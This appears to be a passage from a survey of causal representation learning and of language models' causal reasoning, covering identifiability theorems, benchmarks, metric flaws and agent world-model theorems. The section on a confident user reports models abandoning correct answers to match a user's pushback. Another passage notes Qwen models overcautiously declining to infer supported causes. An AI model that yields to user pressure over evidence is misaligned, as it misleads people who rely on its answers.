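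Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, argue that exact recovery of the causal variables is rarely the right target. In their example, a robot pushes a red block and a blue block. Two models may store the blocks in opposite slots and still make the same predictions and choose the same actions. They propose that any remaining ambiguity should make no difference to the task the model is for.

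### A recent theorem and its assumptions

Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, prove a result about groups of causal variables. In their setting, a smooth function mixes n causal variables z into the observed data, and two different values of z never produce the same observation. The data come from a baseline and K environments, each of which changes the mechanisms of some unknown set of variables. The variables whose mechanisms change in at least one environment form the active block, and the aim is to separate this block from the other variables.

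The proof works with the slope of the log-density, ∇ log p(z), which has one entry per variable. For environment k, take the difference between its slope and the baseline slope:

d⁽ᵏ⁾(z) = ∇ log q⁽ᵏ⁾(z) − ∇ log p(z).

The joint density is a product of one factor per mechanism, so its logarithm is a sum, and the terms for unchanged mechanisms cancel. The remaining terms involve only the changed variables and their direct causes, so all other entries of d⁽ᵏ⁾ are zero. A learner can estimate these differences from the pictures by training a classifier to tell the environments apart, then convert them into its own variables with the chain rule.

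The theorem assumes the following:

- Every direct cause of a variable in the active block is also in the block.
- At almost every value of z, the K differences together span as many directions as the block has variables. This requires at least as many environments as variables in the block.
- Samples within each environment are independent, and the learner knows n.

If the learner finds an encoding that reconstructs every picture perfectly and confines the differences to as many coordinates as the block has variables, then those coordinates are a reversible function of the true block alone.

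Suppose the camera in the two-lamp room can also tilt, and the environments change how people set the lamps but never how the camera tilts. The differences then lie entirely in the r and b directions. If an encoding mixed tilt into its lamp coordinates, the differences would spread to a third coordinate, so the learner can rule out that encoding. The first assumption fails if people turn the red lamp up whenever the camera tilts down. Changing that habit changes how r depends on tilt, so the difference also has an entry for tilt, even though the mechanism that sets the tilt is unchanged.

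The closest earlier theorems for general non-linear mixing required interventions that each changed exactly one variable, cut it off from its causes, and came in matched pairs. Acartürk and colleagues require none of these conditions, but they prove less. The lamp coordinates may still be s and d, so a planner would need to do more work to determine what the red switch does.

The researchers tested the approach on a simulated robot arm filmed by two virtual cameras, with the arm's six joint angles as the hidden variables. In a version that satisfied the older and stronger assumptions, the system learned the individual angles without labels in training, and the researchers then used 1,000 labelled samples to convert its outputs into angles. Typical errors ranged from 7 degrees for the easiest joint to 27 for the hardest. A conventional network trained on about 6,500 labelled poses was slightly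 better on average, with errors of 7 to 22 degrees, and one trained on the full set of labels had errors of only 2 to 6 degrees.

A harder version used continuous video in which the joints moved together, which breaks most of the theorem's assumptions. The researchers measured how much of the variation in the joint angles a designated group of coordinates could explain. Training on the differences between environments raised this share from 23% to 61% when the encoding had 32 coordinates, so the principle apparently tolerates some violation of the assumptions. But the images were simulated with fixed lighting and background, and this second test measures only whether the information ended up in the right group, not whether the encoding represents each joint separately.

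### A simple physical test

Most tests of these methods use simulated data that the inventors generate to fit their own assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) describes a test that uses real equipment. The equipment is a light tunnel, a closed box with a light source at one end and a camera at the other. Between them are two polarising filters on rotating frames, which dim the light by an amount that depends on the angle between the filters. The experimenters control five variables, which are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. Sensors along the tunnel record light intensity, the current the source draws, and noisy readings of both angles.

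The experimenters set the five variables, so they know the right answer. They also choose how the variables depend on each other, so the test can show whether a method copes with a real mixing function, but not whether it can find real causal structure. An ordinary network trained on labelled images can recover all five variables, so the images contain the necessary information.

Gamella and colleagues tested three methods, each of which uses a different kind of extra information. Contrastive CRL, which received 60,000 images, compares a baseline with environments that each shift one variable. CITRIS takes a time series labeled with the variable that the experimenters changed at each step. The multiview method compares sets of sensors that share some causes. Gamella and colleagues also ran all three on a noise-free simulation of the tunnel.

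| Method | Measure | Ideal | Real tunnel | Simulated tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL | Average correlation between true and learned variables | 1 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Contrastive CRL | Corrections needed to the causal graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS | Variation in a true variable that its assigned variables explain | 1 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS | Largest share that wrongly assigned variables explain | 0 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

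Contrastive CRL worked fairly well on the simulation but failed on the real images, where five runs gave five very different causal graphs. Its theory and code assume that the same settings always produce exactly the same image. Real lights flicker and real cameras add noise, and Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to this noise. CITRIS failed on both the simulation and the real images, and they could not establish why.

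The multiview method recovered the three colours from the camera and the light sensors, even though those sensors break one of its assumptions. But it failed to recover the filter angles from the camera and the angle sensors, although each angle sensor reads almost exactly the true angle. The image-processing part of the network had not learned the angles. A network of the same design can learn them from labels, so the problem seems to be the training signal.

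Defenders of the methods have some grounds for complaint. The original work on CITRIS used the true variables to choose between trained models, and Gamella and colleagues omitted this step because a real user wouldn't have those variables. After discussions with Francesco Locatello and others, they also corrected a statement about the measure they used for the multiview method, and clarified that different settings of the tunnel do produce different pictures. The corrections don't change the main finding. Gamella's team had searched widely for good training settings, reproduced the original simulated experiments, and asked the developers of two of the methods for help.

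A method that can't handle five variables in a box is unlikely to handle a street, so a failure here is more informative than a success would be. Finding the variables appears to be the hard part. *CDFM* (2026), a network that learned causal discovery from simulated systems, was given the light tunnel's measured variables as a table, so it only had to infer the graph. The paper reports strong performance.

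### Larger simulations and unreliable scores

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and simulates a much wider range of scenes. The benchmark has about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos of people in rooms, falling and colliding objects, robots and traffic. Each scene has between 3 and 129 causal variables, all of them known. Researchers can also change the simulation to satisfy or break a particular method's assumptions.

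The benchmark uses two main measures. The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, pairs each true variable with one learned variable and averages the correlations. R² measures how much of the variation in the true variables can be predicted from all the learned ones together. In the lamp example, a system that had learned s and d would score 1 on R², because s and d together determine r and b, but it would score 0.71 on MCC, because that is the correlation between s and r.

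On three scenes of simple physics, a network trained on the true variables averaged 0.99 on both MCC and R². The four causal methods averaged 0.58, 0.43, 0.40 and 0.26 on MCC, but three of them scored between 0.84 and 0.97 on R². These three had kept most of the information about the causes without separating it into individual causes. Chen and colleagues note that two of the three were not designed to separate individual variables. On video, no method scored above 0.26 on MCC.

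Chen and colleagues deliberately ignored the methods' assumptions when they generated these scenes. The method with the best MCC needs more environments than the four it received, and its MCC rose clearly in a new scene with enough environments. Incorrect environment labels hurt the results far more than having too few environments. These findings support the theory, but they also mean that a user has to know that the assumptions hold, and there is often no way to check this with real data. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) uses CausalVerse because true causal variables are so hard to obtain for real datasets.

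Researchers have since questioned the measures themselves. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) found that different measures don't always agree. In *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), Joshi, Saulus and colleagues showed that each widely used measure fails in at least one common situation. They built learned variables directly from the true ones, without training any networks, so they knew what each score should have been.

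MCC rises when the true variables are correlated, even if the learned ones remain mixed. For example, the correlation between 0.7r + 0.3b and r is 0.92 if the lamps are independent, and 0.99 if the lamps' correlation is 0.9. In the experiments, mixed representations scored up to 0.97. A representation that had lost nine of ten variables also got a perfect score, because MCC counts only the pairs it can match. Random noise scored 0.83 when there were half as many learned variables as samples.

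The second common measure, DCI-D, checks whether each learned variable helps predict only one true variable. It fell almost to zero for mixed representations that had lost no information. Yet for another mixed representation, it rose from 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of learned variables grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of true ones. R² was the most robust measure, but it doesn't distinguish mixed variables from separate ones.

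All the measures have trouble when one variable is determined by several others. Voltage equals current times resistance, so a system that has learned current and resistance loses no information by leaving voltage out. Joshi and colleagues found that no existing measure detects this kind of redundancy. They add that the data can't determine whether voltage should be included as a variable.

In the light tunnel test of Contrastive CRL, the true variables were correlated, which tends to inflate MCC. The method's score of 0.89 on simulated images may therefore be too high, but inflation can't explain its low score of 0.29 on real images.

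### Predicting the effects of untried gene changes

Cell biologists can perform the kind of interventions that these theorems require. They can raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene and then measure the activity of thousands of others in each cell. But the roughly 20,000 human genes form about 200 million pairs, far too many to test. A model that had found the cell's causal variables should be able to predict the effects of untested changes.

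Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models on this task. Five were foundation models, large networks first trained on measurements from many cells. One dataset came from experiments that raised the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the remaining pairs.

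The simplest competitor added the two single effects on a logarithmic scale. If raising gene A doubles the activity of a third gene, and raising gene B also doubles it, the rule predicts that raising both will multiply it by four. This rule used no data on pairs, and it had smaller errors than all seven models. Some pairs have effects that differ from the sum, but no model identified them better than a baseline that predicted no change.

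The researchers also tested genes that were absent from the training experiments. No deep model consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a prediction that every new gene change would have the average effect of the changes in the training data.

The error was averaged over the 1,000 most active genes, and a typical intervention barely affects most of them. A model could therefore lose on this average and still be more accurate about the few genes that respond strongly. The additive rule also has an advantage wherever gene effects roughly add up. The failure of the seven models counts against the hope that causal variables will emerge from enough raw measurements without further help, but not against the identifiability theorems, since none of the models relies on one.

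In the study, the linear model improved only slightly when it used descriptions of genes that came from large collections of cells nobody had intervened on. It improved more when the descriptions came from interventions in a different type of cell, which suggests that data from interventions help more.

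## Do language models reason about causes or repeat what they have read?

A language model trained on medical journals has learned from the results of many experiments it did not run. In 2023, two groups of researchers reached very different views of what such models can do. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT models about pairs of variables whose causal direction is already known, such as altitude and temperature, and the models scored well. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) reports that the models also outperformed earlier methods on questions about what would have happened under different conditions. Matej Zečević and colleagues instead called language models "causal parrots", which, according to *CRAwDAD* (2025), means that they repeat patterns from their training data.

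### The parrot argument

The argument starts from how language models learn, which is by predicting the next word of a text. People have often written that air gets colder as you go up, and hardly anyone has written that cooling the air raises a mountain. So when a researcher asks whether altitude affects temperature or temperature affects altitude, the right answer is also the more probable text. To give it, the model needs only correlations between words, which belong on the bottom rung of the ladder of causation. The people who wrote the text supplied the causal knowledge, so the model's success neither conflicts with the causal hierarchy theorem nor shows that the model could work out a cause nobody had written about.

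One common error that fits this account is reporting causal links that don't exist, which Zhao and colleagues describe in studies of GPT models. This may happen because writers mark causes with phrases such as "led to" but rarely record that one event did not cause another. Alibaba's Qwen models often make the opposite mistake, declining to infer a cause when the passage contains enough evidence for one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that later training to give cautious answers may be responsible, in which case the errors don't come only from the text a model has read.

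Learning causal facts from text does not show that a language model can only repeat them, because people learn most causal facts second-hand too. A doctor who learned about a drug from a textbook is still reasoning when she works out what it will do to a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses. A better test is how well a model answers questions when no text contains the answer. Researchers can create such questions by inventing or renaming variables, by posing formal problems that require a calculation, or by changing a premise so that the familiar answer becomes wrong.

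### Formal questions and their shortcuts

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, uses invented variables and questions with computable answers. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a program takes a causal graph of yes-or-no variables, a causal engine computes the answer to a question about the graph, and a template turns the question into English. The questions cover all three rungs of the ladder. Every answer is yes or no, so guessing scores about 50%.

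Here is a made-up question in the same style. Zed affects both blick and tarn, and blick affects tarn. Half of all cases have zed. Among cases with zed, tarn occurs in 80% of those without blick and 90% of those with it. Among cases without zed, the figures are 20% and 30%. Would bringing about blick make tarn more likely? Zed is a confounder, so the solver needs the back-door formula. Tarn would occur in 60% of cases if all had blick (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) and in 50% if none did (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), so the answer is yes. Because blick is an invented word, a language model could not have read about its effects, but it could have learned the formula from many books.

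Early language models scored slightly above chance on CLadder. Reasoning models, trained to write out many intermediate steps before answering, do much better. On a sample of 100 questions, *CRAwDAD* reports 92.0% for DeepSeek-R1, 92.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 89.0% for its o1, all well above GPT-4. Current reasoning models regularly exceed 90%. At face value, this is strong evidence against the parrot argument.

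Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and found that many have shortcuts, so a correct answer may not show causal reasoning. Most questions about the effect of a treatment can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. In the blick question, 90% is more than 80%, so the answer is yes, and the solver can ignore zed and the other figures. This shortcut almost always works on CLadder's questions, but it would fail if the figures for cases without zed were 60% without blick and 10% with it, because blick would then lower the overall rate of tarn from 70% to 50%.

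Simple programs can learn these patterns. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many small decision trees, on surface features of the questions. It averaged 87% and reached 100% on one of the ten question types. They also further trained four openly available language models, which had probably never seen CLadder and initially scored between 52% and 64% on it. All four exceeded 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000. The smallest improved about as fast as one roughly ten times its size, which is more consistent with learning a shortcut than with learning to reason.

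Clarke and colleagues then deleted the causal graph and the background conditions from the questions, although both are needed to derive the answer formally. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. But removing apparently unimportant words from some questions changed the answers a great deal. They conclude that strong models have most likely seen CLadder data in training and learned its patterns.

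This shows that a high CLadder score can come from shortcuts, but not that the leading models' scores do. Nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data. A small drop in score after deleting the graph is also ambiguous, because a solver who sees separate figures for cases with and without zed can guess that zed is a confounder. Clarke and colleagues themselves mention two results that point away from shortcuts. Jin's team replaced the nouns with nonsense words and saw almost no change in scores, and another group rated CLadder among the benchmarks least vulnerable to shortcuts.

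Results on CounterBench, a similar set of formal counterfactual questions, are also inconclusive. Clarke and colleagues report that models with high CLadder scores do no better on it than random guessing. But in *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found that six leading models scored between 77% and 86%. Both results could be right if they concern different models, since a model that had only learned CLadder's patterns would fail on other questions.

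Corr2Cause is another formal test, in which a model must decide whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. In the rumour example, the model would have to decide whether the correlations between the three people's versions prove that Ann's influenced Carol's. They don't, because the rumour could have started with Bob or Carol. According to *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025), ordinary language models scored well after extensive training on such questions but failed when the variables were relabelled. A model that only repeated what it had read would fail in the same way, since swapping the names Ann and Carol throughout leaves the logic unchanged. The paper also reports that reasoning models did better on the same questions.

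### Causes described in a passage

Most causal questions that people ask come with a description but no probabilities. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 4,145 short passages, each with three multiple-choice questions. One passage describes a patient whose blocked coronary artery cut off blood to his heart, and whose heart muscle died over the next four hours. The model must say what caused the lack of blood, what would happen if doctors opened the artery, and whether less muscle would have died if they had found the blockage at the first screening.

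Li and colleagues removed every cause-and-effect pair that any of three strong models could link without reading the passage, to stop models from answering from memory. The table shows the percentage of questions that models answered correctly without worked examples. Random guessing would score 20%.

| | Finding a cause in the passage | Predicting the effect of an action | Saying what would have happened otherwise |
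|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 78.0 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (a very small model) | 64.5 | 31.3 | 25.9 |

People score about five points lower on the hardest level than on the easiest, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro score more than 20 points lower. Worked examples raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on counterfactuals to 77.5%, still 13.5 points below people's. Model size matters much more at the harder levels. Qwen's 4-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models both scored about 87% at finding causes, but on counterfactuals the smaller model scored 43% and the larger 61%.

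The mistakes also differ between levels. When Gemini 3 Flash picked the wrong cause, it most often chose a true but irrelevant detail from the passage. On counterfactuals, half of its errors were claims that the passage doesn't support. In the heart example, claiming that opening the artery would halve the patient's risk of death would be such an error, because the passage gives no such figure. When Li and colleagues marked the relevant sentences in the prompt, scores rose by 3 points for finding causes and 4.6 for counterfactuals. So some of the difficulty is in sticking to the evidence rather than working out its consequences.

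METER's levels match Pearl's rungs only approximately. Finding a cause that the text states is mainly reading comprehension, and Zhao and colleagues point out that "intervention" has a looser sense for passages than in causal inference. The filter may also have made the test harder for the models, because it kept pairs that the models had no reason to connect from general knowledge. This would not obviously explain why the gap between models and people widens at each level, since all three questions concern the same passage.

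### Changing the premise

A model can also fail by answering from what it has read instead of from the premise it is given. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Suppose 6 is a prime number. Then is 6 divisible by 2?" The familiar answer is yes, but under the premise it is no. Leading models now answer many short questions of this kind correctly. Wang and colleagues tested six models on IfQA, a set of factual questions with a false premise, and each model matched the expected answer about 90% of the time or more.

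Their own benchmark, WhatIfBench, requires long explanations instead. It has 220 questions from websites such as Worldbuilding Stack Exchange, including historical, scientific and mixed scenarios. A question of this type is what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. Such a question has no single right answer, since one good reply might describe slower growth of the mobile internet and another different portable devices.

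Wang and colleagues therefore score the explanation. GPT-5.4 splits each reply into claims and the causal links between them, then checks whether the reply states each link in the right direction. The share of links that pass makes up half the score. The other half comes from marks of 1 to 10 on several requirements for that question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms.

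GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 (59.1), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (56.3) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (55.1). The other two models scored about 52. Among replies that scored below 60, the most common fault was a causal gap, a consequence with a missing or unsupported step before it. It appeared in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak replies and 61% of Claude's. Drifting away from the premise was less common, at 15% for GPT-5.5 and 30% for Claude.

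The published comparison includes no replies written by people, so these scores don't show that models are worse than people. The instructions also tell the judge to be strict and to choose the lower mark when in doubt. The ranking is more reliable than the absolute numbers. Claude Sonnet 5, as a second judge, put the six models in the same order, and its scores differed by 0.6 points on average. But the ranking also closely follows a general index of model ability, with a rank correlation of 0.94. WhatIfBench may therefore be measuring how well a model writes careful explanations in general, with causal reasoning as only one part of that.

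Lin and colleagues developed a test that needs no answer key. Suppose a baker has 12 eggs and each cake takes three. The model first says how many cakes she can make. It then introduces a change, such as four eggs breaking, and answers again. Finally, it undoes the change and answers a third time. The first and third answers should match, which they call double counterfactual consistency.

Lin and colleagues tested six small open models. On school maths problems, most of the models were right more often than they were consistent, which the researchers take as a sign of memorised answers. On short programming puzzles, the pattern mostly reversed. When a model failed, it was often because it had not undone the change properly. Asking a model again until its first and third answers agreed took about four attempts on average. This generally improved answers to maths problems with altered conditions,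 but on altered programming puzzles it helped the Llama models and made others worse.

But consistency is weak evidence of causal reasoning. A model's first answer is still in its input when it writes the third, so the model can copy it. Lin and colleagues observed this when they rewarded a model for consistency for too long, and they suggest hiding the first answer where it matters. Even with the first answer hidden, a model could get the baker's question right twice and the broken eggs wrong. A mismatch between answers is more informative, although it may only mean that the model worded the reversal badly.

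### Giving in to a confident user

A model may also reason its way to the right answer and then abandon it. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) reports a maths problem in which Llama 3.3 70B correctly added 20 and 25 to get 45, then answered 50 to match the user's suggestion. To test causal reasoning, the paper used 1,000 short stories that each contain a trap, such as a confounder or a reversed cause and effect. After the model judged each story, a user pushed back.

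Under pressure, models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 30.1% of cases on causal questions, compared with 2.1% in maths. Chang and Geng conclude that models become more fragile as the reasoning gets harder. A simpler explanation is that the models were less confident in their causal answers to begin with, and so were easier to sway. Their accuracy on the causal stories was only 33% to 52%, while most scored above 90% on the maths problems even with a misleading hint.

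Chang and Geng then had a second model, which did not know the right answer, check whether each step supported the conclusion. In the strictest version, this auditor named the type of trap and required the model to draw a causal graph before answering again. Accuracy rose by 9.7 points for Llama 3.3 and 8.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but fell by 2.2 for GPT-4o, which changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong to right. About half of the errors the auditor detected remained. In 51 stories, no version of the audit helped any model, because the models drew tidy graphs that supported the same wrong conclusion.

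All five models in the main comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so the 30.1% is weak evidence about current ones. The unfixable stories are more interesting for the dispute over whether models reason or repeat, because they suggest that a model can use the vocabulary and diagrams of causal inference without changing its conclusions in response.

### Choosing the experiments

The tests so far give the model its evidence, but in a blicket experiment the learner has to produce it. A machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it, and the learner has to find out which objects are blickets. Psychologists have used this design with children since 2000, according to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026). Interactive puzzle games also make players learn by acting, and often don't tell them the goal.

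Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave the objects that turn on a machine a new name, "nexioms", to reduce the influence of earlier studies. Two of the four objects were nexioms in the models' trials. Any nexiom turned the machine on under the OR rule, while the AND rule required all the nexioms to be on it together. Players could test any combination and stop when they liked, and then had to name the nexioms and the rule.

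Four objects allow 16 possible sets of nexioms, and two rules make 32 hypotheses. Each test has two outcomes and can at best halve the list, so no strategy can guarantee an answer in fewer than five tests. The AND rule is harder to discover. Under OR, a nexiom lights up the machine on its own, which identifies it. Under AND, every object fails on its own, and the player has to find the one pair out of six that works. Even if a larger group lights up the machine, the player can't tell which objects mattered.

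| Player | Fully correct under AND | Fully correct under OR |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who chose their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
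| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Samiei and colleagues stress that models still lag behind the best human players under the AND rule, but the researchers chose those players for their perfect scores. GPT-5 was right more often than the average adult and, when it succeeded, used slightly fewer tests, 10.4 compared with 11.2. The best players needed 8.5. The samples are small, and the models' 24 trials under each rule covered only six different arrangements, so the differences between neighbouring models in the table may be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chat model is too large for that.

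A model could not have found the nexioms by recalling them, since the answer changed with the arrangement. It could have recalled a good search strategy, because blicket studies have been in print for more than two decades. Later models may also have trained on similar puzzles. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of exercises for reinforcement learning, generates blicket puzzles automatically and supplies past test results. The model must answer "undetermined" when the evidence isn't enough, a rule that is useful for causal reasoning in general. For example, if the machine lit up with a sphere and a cylinder on it and nobody has tested either one separately, the model can't tell whether the sphere alone would light it.

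### What reasoning training and tools fix

Reasoning training helps most on problems that take several steps. On METER, the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next scored higher than the ordinary version by 0.8 points at finding a cause in a passage, 2.4 points at predicting the effect of an action, and 6.1 points on counterfactuals. The reasoning version still trailed people by 20 points on counterfactuals. DeepSeek's reasoning model also did better than its ordinary model on the nexiom task.

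Just asking a model to reason step by step improves scores less reliably. On METER, it raised Llama 3.3's counterfactual score from 62% to 67% but lowered GPT-4o's score on the effects of actions from 78% to 75%. On WhatIfBench, a prompt that guides the model through causal reasoning added 2.6 points to GPT-5.5's score. The remaining errors are mostly skipped steps and claims that the evidence doesn't support.

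None of these papers tests a model released since September 2026. The newest models tested are GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in METER's published scores, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in WhatIfBench, GPT-5 in the nexiom experiment, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Clarke and colleagues' study. Newer models have generally scored higher than older ones, so the gaps may have narrowed since.

A model that can write and run code can avoid arithmetic errors in back-door adjustment. But *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that benchmarks such as CLadder supply the graph and all the numbers, so they don't test whether the evidence justifies a causal conclusion. A program can adjust for the rows in the kidney-stone data, but it can't tell from the table whether adjusting is right.

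In causal inference, identification is choosing what to compute, and estimation is computing it. In *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, Chou et al. (2026) fixed the analysis plan in advance and gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulated data with a known treatment effect. With their supporting software, the model recovered the true effect in nine of ten datasets. Because the plan was fixed, the experiment mainly tests estimation and leaves open how well the model would have chosen the plan.

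Newer benchmarks are meant to separate mistakes in designing a causal analysis from mistakes in carrying it out. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) uses real datasets and requires GPT-5.3 to state its identification strategy and to write and run code for the estimate, so the strategy can be judged separately from the estimate. *CausalVerify* (2026) makes the model commit to a design before it sees any data, so it can't pick whichever analysis gives an attractive result. In one condition, the researchers replace the model's design with a correct one. If this corrects the estimate, the mistake was in the design.

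Models can repeat what they have read even when they are given data to analyse, because they have read about famous datasets. One experiment on job training estimated that the training raised participants' earnings in 1978 by $1,794, a figure that appears throughout the literature on causal inference. Chou et al. therefore disguise the data by resampling the records, renaming the columns and shifting the earnings of the people who received training, so that the true effect is no longer $1,794. A model that was repeating the published figure would still answer $1,794 instead of the new effect.

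## Must an agent that acts well contain a causal model of its world?

One way to find out whether a machine has a causal model is to ask it about causes. Another is to measure how well it acts and prove that nothing without such a model could act that well. Such a proof would connect the problems of causal inference and long-term goals, because it would mean that a system can't pursue distant goals or cope with new conditions without a model of what its actions and other changes cause.

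Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that the good regulator theorem of 1970 proves only that there is a best controller whose action is a fixed function of the system's state. That function may be trivial. A heater that is always on would qualify if leaving it on were the best policy. The theorem is often credited with settling this question in its popular form, which makes the much stronger claim that every good controller of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and Everitt set out to prove something closer to that claim.

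### Coping with changed conditions

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a single decision. It sees some of the variables around it, chooses, and receives a utility, a number that depends on its choice and on those variables. Its regret is the average utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. Richens and Everitt then change the agent's surroundings by intervening on variables, which may mean fixing a variable at one value, shifting it by a set amount, or swapping yes and no. They also allow mixtures, in which chance decides which intervention takes place. The agent is told which change has occurred but gets no practice under the new conditions. An agent that could cope without being told could also cope when told, so any knowledge it needs in the second case it also needs in the first.

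Richens and Everitt make two main assumptions. The first is that the decision does not alter any variable that affects the utility. This holds for a weather forecast or a diagnosis, but not for chess or driving, where each move changes the situation. They expect the result to extend to such cases, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, but they do not prove it. The second is that the best decision depends on the conditions. Otherwise one fixed choice would always be right, and the agent could make it without knowing anything.

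Under these assumptions, they prove that for almost all decision tasks, the best decisions under every mixture of interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the utility, directly or indirectly.

The weather model from the beginning of this subject shows how the proof works. Suppose a skipper must decide whether to stay in harbour before seeing the barometer. She scores 1 for staying in on a stormy day or sailing on a calm one, and 0 otherwise, so she should stay in whenever a storm is more likely than not. The chance of a storm on an ordinary day is 22%, so she sails. Now suppose that with probability q a storm is certain, and that otherwise the day is ordinary. The chance of a storm is then q + (1 − q) × 0.22, which reaches 50% at about q = 0.36. A skipper with no regret switches from sailing to staying in at that point, so anyone who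 observes the value of q at which she switches can calculate the 22%.

An observer can repeat this with the air pressure held low. The skipper now stays in, but she switches to sailing once the chance of a guaranteed calm day passes 0.29. From this the observer calculates a 70% chance of storms at low pressure. Repeating the exercise at normal pressure gives 10%, so pressure affects storms. Low pressure must also occur on 20% of days, because only that share gives the overall chance of storms, 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22. The observer has the whole model of pressure and storms without looking at any weather records.

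A skipper who thought that low barometer readings cause storms would do well until somebody pushed the needle down. She would then expect a storm with 60% probability, stay in port, and score 0.22 on average when she could have scored 0.78 by sailing.

No real agent has zero regret, so Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version. If the skipper may lose up to 0.1 on average, she can choose wrongly whenever the chance of a storm is between 45% and 55%. Her switching point can then lie anywhere between q = 0.29 and q = 0.42, and the observer can tell only that the ordinary chance of a storm is between 13% and 29%. In general, when regret is small, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to it. The observer may also miss weak causal links.

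"Almost all" has the same meaning here as in the causal hierarchy theorem. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a task where only the average outcome matters and a variable changes the spread of outcomes but not their average.

Conversely, an agent with the right causal model can find the best decision under any of these changes, and for any other utility that depends on the same variables. Richens and Everitt suggest that this might explain how training on narrow objectives can produce general competence.

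They don't claim that training will produce a causal model. The causal hierarchy theorem still applies, so an agent can't learn the model if its training data fit several models equally well. Suppose a program learns from patient records to predict a disease from a blood marker. A drug that lowers the marker will prevent the disease if the marker causes it, but not if the disease raises the marker. To predict well among patients who take the drug, the program has to know which is true. As with the vitamin survey, it can't learn this from the records alone. Being robust to such changes is therefore at least as hard as discovering the causes.

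### Pursuing many goals

This setting leaves out long-term goals, because the agent decides once and its decision doesn't affect its environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a second theorem, about agents that act repeatedly. It addresses an old dispute over whether intelligent agents need a model of the world. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses. Many reinforcement learning systems now perform a wide range of tasks without an explicit world model, which seems to support him.

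The agent in the theorem acts in an environment with a finite number of states. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability, P. A world model here means an estimate of every one of these probabilities. The agent always observes the current state, has at least two actions, and can reach any state from any other.

A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal of depth n is a sequence of n simple goals to be achieved in order. Goals can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either carry out a series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

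The agent has a failure rate, δ. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.5, this agent must succeed at least 40% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can then work out each probability P from the agent's choices, with an estimate P̂ that satisfies

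|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For example, if P = 0.2, n = 101 and δ = 0.5, the error is at most √(0.32/50) = 0.08. Making the goals 100 times as deep cuts the bound to about a tenth. Even an agent that fails most of the time must therefore hold an accurate model if its failure rate doesn't rise on deep enough goals.

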